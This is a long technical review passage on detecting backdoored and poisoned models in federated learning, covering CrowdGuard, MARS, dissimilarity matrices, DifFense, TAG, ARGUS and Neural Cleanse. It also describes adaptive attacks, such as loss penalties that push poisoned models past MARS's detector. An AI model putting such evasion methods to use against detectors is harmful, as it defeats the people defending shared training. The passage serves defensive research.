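Möllering adapted activation clustering to federated learning and to semantic backdoors. The server never receives the training data, so after each round it runs the new global model on its own test images and clusters the resulting activations. Clients could do the same with their private data and report the result.

This changes what the method can detect, because activation clustering finds poisoned pictures rather than poisoned models. If nothing in the test set triggers the backdoor, there is no second group of pictures to find. Möllering states explicitly that the test set must contain backdoor inputs, and argues that this is reasonable for semantic backdoors because their inputs occur naturally, so at least a few should turn up.

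That is optimistic even for cars in front of a striped wall, which are so rare in CIFAR-10 that a server with 10,000 test pictures would have only 2.4 of them on average. A client with 100 test pictures, as in the thesis when the data were evenly divided, would have none about 98% of the time. For trojans the condition fails by definition. Although the method was invented to detect trojans, it can't detect them in federated learning because only the attacker holds triggered pictures.

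Möllering's experiment met the condition artificially, by adding the backdoor pictures to the test set. It started from five clean CIFAR-10 models and planted the striped-wall backdoor in each. The backdoor accuracy was about 59% in one poisoned model, 90% in another and 100% in the other three. Möllering compressed the activations with ICA or with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. These are the averages for PCA and k-means, with standard deviations in brackets:

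| Measure | Clean, 3 components | Poisoned, 3 components | Clean, 15 components | Poisoned, 15 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures in the smaller cluster | 29% (7) | 19% (12) | 29% (7) | 19% (10) |
| Distance between cluster centres | 10.9 (4.5) | 13.3 (7.3) | 11.0 (4.5) | 13.5 (7.8) |
| Silhouette score | 0.36 (0.06) | 0.45 (0.15) | 0.22 (0.06) | 0.29 (0.16) |

All the averages differ in the expected direction, but the poisoned values vary so much that they overlap with the clean ones. A detector also has to check all ten classes, since it doesn't know which label the attacker chose, and it flags the model if any class exceeds the threshold. With three components, this gave the following results:

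| Silhouette threshold | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.41 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.45 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.47 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.49 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Many of these false positives occur because the test checks ten classes. A threshold of 0.49 is two standard deviations above the clean average, so if the scores are normally distributed, a clean class exceeds it about 2% of the time. With ten clean classes, at least one exceeds it in about 20% of models. Some of the correct detections may also be accidental, with a clean class exceeding the threshold instead of the poisoned one.

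Möllering dropped the method without trying it in live training, and found the failure surprising because a neural network should treat natural and artificial triggers alike. The cause was probably the small share of poisoned pictures rather than the type of trigger, since k-means is poor at isolating a dozen points from a thousand. Chen and colleagues worked with classes in which around a tenth or more of the pictures were poisoned. If Möllering added only the 12 original striped-wall cars, they made up about 1% of the pictures labelled "bird". The smaller cluster held 19% of those pictures on average, so it must then have consisted mostly of real birds.

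One result in the thesis's appendix looks better. With ICA and 15 components, the silhouette score averaged 0.12 for clean classes and 0.25 for poisoned ones, a gap of more than three clean standard deviations. With ten components, the gap was less than one standard deviation, so the better result may be due to chance, since Möllering tried many combinations on five models. The thesis reports threshold results only for PCA.

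### Comparing models instead of pictures

CrowdGuard, which Rieger and colleagues compared with BaFFLe, detects backdoors without needing backdoor inputs. Each validator runs its own ordinary pictures through all the round's local models and looks for models whose hidden layers respond unusually. Rieger and colleagues argue that even an attacker who leaves the labels of ordinary pictures unchanged must change how some neurons in the deeper layers behave.

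This is plausible but not necessarily true. A network could contain neurons that stay inactive on every ordinary picture and respond only to the trigger. Its hidden layers would then look normal on all of a validator's data. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces backdoors this separate from the rest of the network.

A validator measures each local model m in five steps:

1. Run a picture through m and through the global model G. For each layer, measure the distance d between the two models' outputs.
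2. Divide d by the same distance for the validator's own local model. The result, r, is the change in m relative to the change in a model that the validator trusts.
3. Replace r with (r − 1)², and put a minus sign in front if r is less than 1.
4. Average the results over all pictures with the same true label, separately for each layer.
5. Put the averages for all labels and layers into one list that describes m.

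The third step exaggerates large differences. Suppose that, for some picture and layer, the validator's own model is 2.0 from the global model, another clean model is 2.2 from it, and a poisoned model is 4.0 from it. The ratios to the validator's distance are 1.1 and 2.0, and subtracting 1 and squaring gives 0.01 and 1. The poisoned model's distance is less than twice the other clean model's, but its score is 100 times as high.

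The validator does all this twice, once with Euclidean distance and once with cosine distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, while cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. If a poisoned model doubled every output of a layer, the cosine distance would be zero but the Euclidean distance would be large. The CIFAR-10 network in the experiments provides outputs from five hidden layers and a final one, so a validator with pictures of all ten classes describes each model with 60 numbers per kind of distance. CrowdGuard uses every layer because an attacker could otherwise hide the backdoor in a layer it skipped.

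### From measurements to a verdict

PCA then reduces each model's list to a single number. In experiments by Rieger and colleagues, this number preserved at least 65% of the variation among models and usually more than 80%.

If most clients are honest, the median of these numbers should belong to a clean model. The validator measures every other model's distance from the median and compares the distances above it with those below it. If all the models are clean, the two sets should look similar, but a group of poisoned models will make the distances on one side larger. The validator uses three significance tests, each at a level of 0.01, to compare the means, variances and overall distributions of the two sets, and two other rules to check for single outliers.

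If any of the five tests is positive, the validator splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as poisoned, and repeats the analysis on the rest. It stops when all five tests are negative or when it has removed almost half of the models. Repeating the analysis matters when attackers plant different backdoors, because their models may form several groups and a single split would miss some of them.

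Running five checks on two kinds of distance creates many chances for false alarms. The usual boxplot rule marks about 0.7% of normally distributed values as outliers, so it would mark at least one of 20 clean models about 13% of the time. (A lower significance level makes the tests less sensitive, not more sensitive as the paper states.) The server must therefore combine votes in a way that tolerates some mistakes by honest validators as well as false votes by malicious ones.

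Each validator sends one bit per model and always votes to accept its own. Under a simple majority, one honest validator's mistake can be enough for a poisoned model to be accepted. Suppose nine of 20 clients are malicious and vote to accept everything. The server then rejects a poisoned model only if all 11 honest validators recognise it, because ten votes out of 20 are not a majority.

CrowdGuard instead treats each validator's 20 bits as a single list. The server clusters the lists into two groups and adopts the most common list in the larger one. Rieger and colleagues found that when one honest validator overlooked one poisoned model, a simple majority vote caught eight of the nine poisoned models and CrowdGuard's method caught all nine. CrowdGuard's method also caught all nine when two honest validators made such mistakes.

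### What the experiments covered

The default experiment used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious, and began after 1,000 rounds of training. Each client had 2,560 images, and the classes were divided so that clients' data overlapped as little as possible. The attackers planted the striped-wall backdoor using constrain-and-scale. CrowdGuard correctly classified all nine poisoned models and all 11 clean ones. Main-task accuracy was 62.0%, the same as with no attack.

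Rieger and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. They replaced the striped wall with a pixel pattern or with label flipping, and planted two backdoors at once. They varied the malicious share from 5% to 45% of 20 clients, and tested up to 49% of 100 clients. They also split the data among clients in many ways, from completely separate classes to an even mixture. CrowdGuard made no errors apart from one case at the very start of training.

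The pixel-pattern result matters most for trojans because it suggests that a trojan changes a model's hidden layers even on pictures without the trigger. A test based on these changes could therefore detect trojans using only the data clients already have. However, the result seems to come from one round in one setting. The nine poisoned models all came from attackers using the same method, so they are closer to one test than to nine. The metric made no errors across dozens of other settings, which is stronger evidence that it works, though nearly all of those settings used the striped wall.

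As with BaFFLe, it isn't clear that the backdoor itself causes the signal. Constrain-and-scale adds a term to the loss that honest clients don't use, and that term alone could alter the hidden layers. Rieger and colleagues didn't test for this with a client that trains on honest data using the attacker's loss. They did check that CrowdGuard accepts honest clients with unusual data. In a round with no attackers, where 40% of clients held mainly the same class, it rejected nobody.

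The exception came in round 0, when the global model was still random, and the paper contradicts itself about what happened. According to its text, CrowdGuard accepted every model, including the poisoned ones. Its results table gives a true-positive rate of 100% and a true-negative rate of 0%, which by the paper's definitions means that it rejected every model. The text is more likely to be right. Every validator votes to accept its own model, so the list that the server adopts can't reject all 20, and the table's figures would fit the text if someone had swapped the meanings of "positive" and "negative" in that row. Either way, the backdoor accuracy stayed at 0%, and CrowdGuard made no errors from round 1 onwards.

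### Attackers who adapt to CrowdGuard

Rieger and colleagues tried two ways of adapting the attack. In one, the attacker penalised the distance between its model's parameters and the global model's. In the other, it trained a clean model, then tried to make the poisoned model's hidden layers match the clean one's. The first was harder for CrowdGuard to detect, so they made it their default attack. Changing the weight of the penalty made no difference to the results, and neither did splitting the attackers into two groups, one with 10% poisoned data and the other with 30%.

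Rieger and colleagues give the same main reason as Andreina and colleagues did for BaFFLe, that the attacker can't tune its model to other clients' private pictures. But their default setup makes such tuning unusually difficult because it keeps the clients' data as separate as possible. An attacker who matches hidden layers on pictures of ships is unlikely to succeed on another client's pictures of frogs. If all clients have similar pictures, a match on the attacker's data should carry over much better to the validators' data. Rieger and colleagues did test evenly mixed data, but apparently only with the default attack. A harder test for CrowdGuard would combine such data with an attacker who imitates a clean model's hidden layers.

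### What CrowdGuard costs

Unlike BaFFLe's validators, which need only the global model, CrowdGuard's need every client's local model, which secure aggregation is meant to conceal. Rieger and colleagues solve this with trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into. Clients send their encrypted models to one of these environments on the server, which forwards them to others on the validators' machines. Before sending anything, each side checks that the other is running the approved code.

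This means trusting hardware instead of cryptography. Researchers have extracted data from such hardware, and the paper leaves those attacks out of its threat model. A malicious client can also still validate dishonestly by supplying false pictures to test the models on. Möllering had suggested using trusted hardware for the training itself, so that a malicious client couldn't change the loss function or scale up its update, but did not build such a system.

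A validator takes an average of 29.5 seconds to check 20 models inside the trusted environment. (The paper later gives 25.5 seconds, but the times for the individual steps add up to the higher figure.) Without the protection, the same work takes 18.1 seconds on the processor, or 12.8 with a graphics card. The hidden layers output 94,218 numbers per picture. At four bytes each, the numbers for 2,560 pictures take up about 1 GB of protected memory, which is a lot for a phone.

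Bandwidth is a bigger problem in large federations. If each client receives every other client's model, a round takes 380 transfers with 20 clients and 9,900 with 100. For a 10 MB model and 20 clients, each validator downloads 190 MB, about the same as BaFFLe's uncompressed history. Rieger and colleagues have in mind small groups of institutions with powerful computers, such as hospitals. In a larger federation, the server could use only some clients as validators, but then an honest majority among all clients would no longer guarantee an honest majority among the validators.

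In return, the server can remove the poisoned models from a round and keep the rest, and it can exclude clients that keep sending poisoned models, neither of which is possible with BaFFLe.

A designer who wants to keep ordinary secure aggregation could try measuring hidden layers in successive global models instead. Möllering suggested something similar after activation clustering failed, because the clusters visibly changed when a backdoor entered the model, even though the poisoned pictures didn't form their own cluster. Such a test would fit into BaFFLe's framework without other changes. But it would lose CrowdGuard's main advantage, which is comparing models that all started from the same point in the same round. The signal would also be weaker if the attacker's update was only one of many in the average.

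### MARS: scoring neurons without any pictures

Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, remove the need for clients' data. Their server examines the parameters of each local model and nothing else. They start from a quantity called backdoor energy, which is the average change in a neuron's output when someone adds the trigger to a picture. The server can't calculate this because it has neither the trigger nor the pictures, but it can calculate part of an upper bound:

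energy of a neuron in layer l ≤ K(neuron) × K(layer 1) × … × K(layer l − 1) × average change to the picture

K is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a difference between two inputs. For a simple neuron with weights 3 and 4, K is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so changing the input by a distance of 1 changes the output by at most 5. All neurons in the same layer share every factor in the bound except K(neuron), so MARS uses K(neuron) as the neuron's score.

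The server keeps the highest 5% of scores in each layer and splits the models into two clusters by the distribution of these scores. It rejects the cluster with the higher scores, unless the two clusters are so similar that there is probably no attack. The comparison ignores which neurons have the high scores, since two attackers may implant the same backdoor in different neurons. In an example from the paper, two poisoned models have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 5, 3, 2, 2, and a clean one has 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Comparing the scores position by position puts the first poisoned model closer to the clean one than to the other poisoned one. Sorting each list before averaging the differences gives a distance of 0.4 between the poisoned models and at least 2 between either of them and the clean one.

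Wan and colleagues tested MARS with 20 clients per round, four of them malicious. Besides model replacement, they used CerP and 3DFed, two newer attacks that train poisoned models to resemble honest ones. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Attack | Backdoor accuracy, plain averaging | Backdoor accuracy, MARS | Poisoned models found | Clean models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, model replacement | 99.7% | 9.4% | 100% | 0% |
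| Trojan, CerP | 93.7% | 10.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Trojan, 3DFed | 96.8% | 9.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Striped wall | 80.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 0% |

The trojan figures stay near 10% because Wan and colleagues include pictures that already belong to the target class, so a clean model would score about the same. Against 3DFed, backdoor accuracy stayed above 90% with six older defences and with BackdoorIndicator, a 2024 detector. Wan and colleagues did not include CrowdGuard in the comparison. MARS is also fast, at 6.6 seconds per round compared with 2.1 for plain averaging, and it sends no extra data. But the server must see individual models, so MARS cannot be used with secure aggregation.

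MARS detected both trojans and a semantic backdoor with the same settings, which suggests that the two types change the parameters in similar ways. But it missed a fifth of the poisoned models when attackers simply flipped labels in their training data. That attack noticeably lowers accuracy, so a check like BaFFLe's would complement MARS well.

The score comes from an upper bound on how much a trigger could change a neuron, which can be larger than the actual change, and MARS keeps only a part of the bound that contains nothing about the trigger. A neuron that responds strongly to a bird's beak can therefore have a high score too. Wan and colleagues overstate what the score measures when they describe it as a direct measure of malice, in contrast to the looser statistics that other defences use. Poisoned models had more high scores in experiments, but an attacker may be able to change this.

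The paper's own adaptive test confirms this. Wan and colleagues added a penalty on high scores to the attacker's loss. MARS still made no errors when the penalty was small, but a larger penalty pushed the poisoned models' scores below those of the clean models. MARS then accepted all the poisoned models and rejected almost all the clean ones. The resulting global model had a backdoor accuracy of 100% and a main-task accuracy of 10%, as one would expect if it gave the target label to every picture. A plain accuracy check would have caught this, but MARS doesn't include one.

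A modified version that keeps the larger cluster, rather than the one with lower scores, detected every poisoned model at all the penalties tested. Like CrowdGuard, it needs most clients to be honest, whereas the original worked even when 95% of clients were malicious. Both versions need the two groups' scores to differ. The poisoned models' scores must pass through the range of the clean ones somewhere between the small penalty and the larger one, and Wan and colleagues report no results for penalties between the two.

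## Comparing models by their outputs

A classifier scores every class and labels a picture with the highest-scoring one. BaFFLe checks only the label, so it counts a picture of a car as correct whether the model scores it 0.9 for "car" or 0.5 for "car" and 0.4 for "bird", although the second result is close to a mistake. Planting a backdoor may shift the scores of many ordinary pictures without changing their labels. A test that uses all the scores could detect this shift without examining the model's hidden layers, which CrowdGuard uses, or its parameters, which MARS uses.

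### Representational dissimilarity matrices

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares models by how differently each one responds to pairs of inputs. In each round, the server runs 100 test examples from every class through each client's local model. For every pair of examples, it measures the cosine distance between the model's scores for the two. These distances form a representational dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column per example.

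Suppose the server has one picture each of a car, a truck and a bird, and three clients return models. Clients A and B are honest, while C has planted a backdoor that makes some cars birds. The scores in this invented example are for "car", "truck" and "bird", in that order:

| | Client A | Client B | Client C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the car | 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.0, 0.4 |
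| Scores for the truck | 0.2, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Scores for the bird | 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Distance, car to truck | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Distance, car to bird | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Distance, truck to bird | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

All three models label all three pictures correctly, so BaFFLe's error counts would be the same for each. But in C's model the car is closer to the bird than to the truck.

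The server then compares clients by the Pearson distance between their lists of distances. This is 1 minus the correlation, so it is 0 if the two lists rise and fall in perfect proportion and 2 if one falls in perfect proportion as the other rises. Here it is 0.002 between A and B, 1.75 between A and C, and 1.70 between B and C. Correlations between lists of three numbers are often this extreme. With ten classes, the real method uses 1,000 examples, so each list has 499,500 distances, one for each pair of examples.

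Zhang and colleagues apply the Local Outlier Factor to these distances, as BaFFLe does, but they compare the clients in one round instead of successive global models. The server removes every client that scores above 1.5, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats this until no client exceeds the threshold. Repetition helps because several malicious clients can be each other's neighbours, which makes them look normal until the most obvious ones are removed.

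A fixed threshold still misses some attackers when clients' data differ a lot, so the method can lower it. The lower threshold is the average outlier score of the clients that are further than average from everyone else. Using it in every round would also flag honest clients, because some client is always further away than average. So the server lowers the threshold only if those clients are further from the others than any honest client was early in training, which assumes that nobody attacked then.

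### Results on images and text

The experiments used ten clients, three image datasets and two collections of text. The backdoors were trojans, triggered by a small square of pixels or the word "Hoo". Zhang and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 0% to 40% in steps of ten, attacked in round 10, 20 or 30, and divided the data evenly or unevenly, which makes 30 configurations per dataset. They report the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error:

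F1 = 2 × attackers caught / (2 × attackers caught + false positives + false negatives)

The average was 98.2% with evenly divided data and 97.0% with non-IID data, for an overall average of 97.6%. Spectral, an older detector that flags clients when a neural network reconstructs their updates worse than average, scored 62.8% and 56.8% respectively.

That gap exaggerates the difference in how well the two methods find attackers. F1 is not informative when there are no attackers, and the published averages fit a rule that scores such a round 1 if the detector flags nobody and 0 otherwise. Three of every 15 rounds have no attackers, and Spectral always flags somebody, so under this rule its average drops by 20 points. On handwritten digits with evenly divided data, it identified the attackers perfectly in every attacked round and still averaged 80%. Its false positives are still a real weakness.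 It flagged three to six of the ten clients in rounds where all were honest, whereas the newer method flagged one client in 30 such rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also tried other kinds of attack, with these results:

| Attack | Dataset | F1, even data | F1, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Handwritten digits | 100% | 96% |
| Semantic backdoor (green cars, racing stripes, striped walls) | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |
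| Attack that keeps updates close to honest ones | Clothing | 100% | 100% |

Each figure averages only five settings, but the method clearly isn't limited to one type of backdoor.

It is less clear what the method detects. In the image experiments, honest clients trained for five passes over their data and attackers for ten. A client that trains twice as long will probably get unusual scores even if its data are clean, and the paper reports no control for this. In the text experiments, every client trained for one pass, and the method made one mistake in 60 rounds. But the text backdoors were easier to detect because they damaged the models' ordinary accuracy.

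Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the method. They argue that such an attacker would have to poison less data or use fewer clients, leaving the backdoor too weak to matter. However, constrain-and-scale lets an attacker penalise unusual scores in the same way as unusual parameters, and the stealthy attack in the table penalised only parameters. The server's test pictures are private, but they are a single dataset, and BaFFLe missed the most adaptive attacks when the server alone tested models.

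### BaFFLe against triggers

Zhang and colleagues used BaFFLe as a baseline, so their experiments test it on trojans, which Andreina and colleagues never did. BaFFLe judges only the global model, so Zhang and colleagues converted their own method's results into one verdict per round. BaFFLe's F1 was 15 points lower than their method's with evenly divided data and 20 points lower with non-IID data. Their method made almost no mistakes when judging whole rounds, so BaFFLe's F1 must have averaged about 85% and 79%, respectively. Attackers were present in 12 of every 15 rounds. If Zhang and colleagues pooled the rounds to calculate F1, as their description suggests, a test that rejected every model would have scored 89%.

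In another experiment, 40% of clients attacked round after round. BaFFLe lowered backdoor accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average but left it above 45%, while the dissimilarity method kept it below 5% on every dataset.

As in the *CrowdGuard* rerun, the conditions were unfavourable for BaFFLe. The image models trained for only 20 rounds and the attack began in round 10, so BaFFLe had to learn what was normal from the first ten rounds.

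Even so, BaFFLe had some effect on trojans. With two logos as triggers, backdoor accuracy was:

| Trigger and dataset | Even data, no defence | Even data, BaFFLe | Non-IID, no defence | Non-IID, BaFFLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright logo, digits | 60.2% | 23.6% | 17.0% | 1.3% |
| Apple logo, digits | 83.8% | 29.2% | 36.3% | 13.6% |
| Copyright logo, clothing | 52.9% | 7.0% | 38.3% | 9.5% |
| Apple logo, clothing | 79.7% | 48.1% | 50.7% | 42.7% |

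BaFFLe did best in a text experiment where the model sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and eight of the 20 clients were malicious. Backdoor accuracy was 99.7% without a defence. BaFFLe reduced it to 9.7% with evenly divided data and 2.4% with non-IID data, while the dissimilarity method reduced it to 4.2% and 3.8%. Main-task accuracy was a few points lower under BaFFLe, which rejects whole rounds.

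The likely reason is that the text attack had large side effects. Without a defence, it cut main-task accuracy to 10.5%, about the level of random guessing, while the logos left accuracy almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for BaFFLe's better scores on text. Per-class errors can therefore reveal a trojan only if planting it changes the model's ordinary mistakes, and a competent attacker can plant a pixel pattern without changing them much.

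### Inputs on which models disagree

A server can also look beyond ordinary pictures. Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*, adapted a technique from software engineering. Differential testing feeds the same input to several programs that should do the same job, and looks for inputs on which they disagree. Their detector, DifFense, searches for such inputs as follows:

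1. Run a few clean pictures of one class through every local model and average each model's scores.
2. Split the models into two groups according to these averages.
3. Alter the pictures in the direction that moves the centres of the two groups further apart.
4. Repeat this 20 times, then move on to the next class.

Each model in the smaller group gets a suspicion score equal to the distance between the two centres. Models in the larger group get a score of twice their group's spread. The server averages these scores over all classes and removes the models furthest from the median.

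The altered pictures don't have to contain the trigger, as long as they reveal a difference between models that ordinary pictures don't. In an example from the paper, a poisoned model gave the altered pictures an unusually high score for the attacker's target label, so the search can reveal what the backdoor does as well as who planted it.

Kim and colleagues used 20 pictures and ten clients per round. On CIFAR-10, DifFense caught every attacker, whether the backdoor was a white square or a set of unusual cars, but it also flagged 5% to 7% of honest clients, or roughly one honest update every two rounds. With one standard outlier rule, false positives rose to 23%, and with another, DifFense missed every attacker. Kim and colleagues designed their own rule to avoid both problems, but they compared all three rules on the same semantic backdoor they used to evaluate the method.

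The attackers also multiplied their updates by ten, or by less when several attacked together. If the server queries the models as submitted, this scaling may account for much of the disagreement.

According to Kim and colleagues, the server only needs to send inputs to the models and collect their outputs, without seeing their parameters. But altering a picture in the right direction requires a gradient, which the server can't calculate exactly without the parameters. It could estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time, but a CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, and the search takes 20 steps for each class.

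*Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) also uses altered inputs. The server finds changes to clean images that fool a provisional average of the clients' models, then tests each client's model on the altered images to decide how much to trust it.

### How far honest training moves a model

Both Zhang's and Kim's methods need a group of honest clients to compare the others with. *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)* (Lavond, Cheng and Li, 2024) instead compares clients with a trusted user whose data are known to be clean. In every round, this user trains the current global model as a client would. The server measures how far this training moves the model's logits, the raw scores that are converted to probabilities, and removes any client whose training moves them much further.

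The measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For each class, the server calculates this distance between a client's logits and the global model's, using the trusted user's data, and keeps the largest value. The threshold is

threshold = s × (largest distance for the trusted user)

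where s is at least 1. For example, if the trusted user's largest distance is 0.15 and s is 2, the server accepts a client at 0.22 and removes one at 0.41.

Lavond and colleagues give a partial justification for doubling. Suppose an honest client's distance for each class is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a limit for that class, and let b be the highest of these limits. The distance for the class with limit b averages b/2, so the client's largest distance over all classes averages at least b/2. Twice that average is at least b, which no honest client exceeds. They concede that real distances may not be uniform. They used s = 2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but 1.1 on STL-10, so a defender would have to tune s.

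Doubling also fails if honest training moves the model too far. The distance can't exceed 1, so if the trusted user's distance is above 0.5, the threshold is above 1 and no client can exceed it. Lavond and colleagues smooth the threshold over time because they found that a malicious client could otherwise get through by chance in some rounds.

The tests of TAG used hard conditions, with the same malicious clients taking part in every round from the start and making up as much as 40% of the clients in each round. One of the two attacks was the split-trigger attack by Xie and colleagues, which Andreina and colleagues had not tested. TAG stopped both attacks on all three datasets without much loss of accuracy. Neither taking medians or trimmed means of the updates nor using FLTrust, another defence that relies on clean data, achieved this.

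But the attackers again trained for longer than the honest clients, with up to twice as many passes on CIFAR-10. This matters even more here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, because TAG measures how far training has moved the model. An attacker who trained more gently would move it less, but the backdoor might be weaker.

### Clean data, individual models and unusual clients

These detectors need different amounts of clean data, but all of them need access to the clients' separate models:

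| Method | Clean data at the server | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 examples per class | An honest majority and an attack-free start |
| Kim and colleagues | About 20 pictures, possibly all of one class | An honest majority and gradients from each model |
| Lavond and colleagues | A small dataset to train and test on | One extra client's worth of training per round |

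None of these methods works with ordinary secure aggregation. A BaFFLe validator could still use the same signal by computing a dissimilarity matrix for each new global model from the validator's own pictures and checking whether the latest matrix has changed unusually. With 500 pictures, it would have 124,750 pairs to compare instead of 20 error rates. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only local models.

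Non-IID data cause a more basic problem. A client with many images of cars and trucks but few of birds will learn to separate cars from trucks unusually well and may get worse at birds. Its dissimilarity matrix will be unusual, and its logits may move further than the trusted user's. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine detectors that remove suspicious clients in six non-IID settings and found that performance fell substantially. Such detectors assume that honest clients resemble one another, which stops being true as their data diverge. In the extreme case, each honest client has only one class and trains the model to give all of that client's examples the same label, as an attacker does.

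The experiments above were much milder than the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, which drew the clients' shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. Zhang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used 0.9, and Lavond and colleagues used 1 for their uneven data. Ten clients sharing CIFAR-10 also have about 5,000 pictures each, ten times as many as in that benchmark, which makes honest models more alike.

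### Neighbours checking each other

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant, or node, sends its model to a few neighbours and averages the ones it receives. BaFFLe and CrowdGuard need a server to coordinate validation, so neither works here without changes. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a detector designed for this setting.

When a node receives a model, it looks for a small pattern that makes the model give the node's own pictures the same label. Non-IID data produce many false alarms, so finding such a pattern is not enough to reject the model. For example, if a neighbour's data are mostly pictures of ships, its model is biased towards predicting "ship", and adding a meaningless pattern to other pictures may be enough to make the model label them as ships. The node therefore compares its pattern with those found by the sender's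 other neighbours. If the model contains a real trigger, they should all find a similar pattern in the same place in the picture, whereas patterns caused by unbalanced data tend to differ between neighbours.

The node rejects the model if at least one other neighbour, or more in stricter settings, has found a sufficiently similar pattern. Biswas and colleagues needed no examples of attacks to set the similarity threshold. They simulated 10,000 pairs of random patterns and chose a value that only 1% of the pairs exceeded.

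In tests on CIFAR-10, ARGUS ran on 16 nodes, two of them malicious, with three neighbours per node. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.25, which makes the data very uneven, nodes that relied only on their own searches rejected 82% of all models. Checking with neighbours reduced this to 14%, about the same as for an ideal defence that knew who the attackers were. Backdoor accuracy was 6.9%, compared with 78.0% without a defence, and main-task accuracy was within three points of the ideal defence's.

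Part of this improvement comes from ARGUS nodes sharing the patterns themselves, whereas BaFFLe's votes don't show whether two validators object for the same reason. Sharing the patterns adds less than 0.1 MB to about 59 MB of traffic per round, but searching for them made rounds 3.7 to 9 times as long.

ARGUS looks for patches of pixels, so Biswas and colleagues exclude semantic backdoors, which have no patch to recover. ARGUS also depends on honest nodes being able to confirm each other's findings. When the researchers arranged the nodes in a ring with the two attackers side by side, each attacker had only one honest neighbour, and no other node could confirm its findings. Backdoor accuracy reached 48.5% on those two honest nodes and averaged 5.7% on the rest.

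## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A validator has no pictures that carry a trojan's trigger, but it has the model, which must respond to the trigger if the trojan works. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this response to reconstruct a pattern that acts like the trigger, given only the model and some clean pictures. ARGUS's nodes run this kind of search on their neighbours' models.

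Making a clean model label every picture "bird" requires large changes to the pictures, since cars, frogs and ships differ from birds in many ways. If the model contains a trojan with the target label "bird", adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the trigger. Attackers tend to keep triggers small so that people don't notice them. A label that requires a much smaller change than the others is therefore probably the target of a trojan.

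### Searching for the smallest mask

The search describes a change to a picture with a mask m, which says where to change it, and a pattern Δ, which says what to put there. For each pixel:

new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × Δ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. Every picture gets the same mask and pattern. For each label t, the search keeps the model fixed and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

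(loss for label t on the changed pictures) + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The loss is small when the model gives the changed pictures the label t. The sum of the mask values measures the size of the change, so a patch that fully covers a 4×4 square has a size of 16. The search adjusts λ as it runs to make the mask as small as possible while more than 99% of the changed pictures still get the label t.

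The detector then compares the mask sizes for all labels. It measures their spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median size:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

If the sizes follow a normal distribution, the constant 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. The detector flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. In this invented example, a model has ten classes and a trojan whose target label is "bird":

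| Label | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 74 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Car | 64 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Bird | 12 | 56 | 6.3 |
| Cat | 58 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Deer | 67 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 62 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Frog | 71 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Horse | 69 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ship | 80 | 12 | 1.3 |
| Truck | 76 | 8 | 0.9 |

The median size is 68 and the MAD is 6, so the denominator is 8.9 and the detector flags any mask smaller than about 50. If the detector used the mean and standard deviation instead, the bird's mask would be only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, because a single extreme value inflates the standard deviation.

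Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The target label's index was above 3 in all six, and no label in the matching clean models reached 2. For a 4×4 white square, the search found masks of size 12.0 in the digit model and 14.7 in the traffic-sign model, both in the right place. In two face models, where the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the masks were in the wrong place and much smaller than the real triggers (311 compared with 3,481, and 574 compared with 3,598). The search therefore finds something that activates the trojan, but it may not look like the attacker's trigger.

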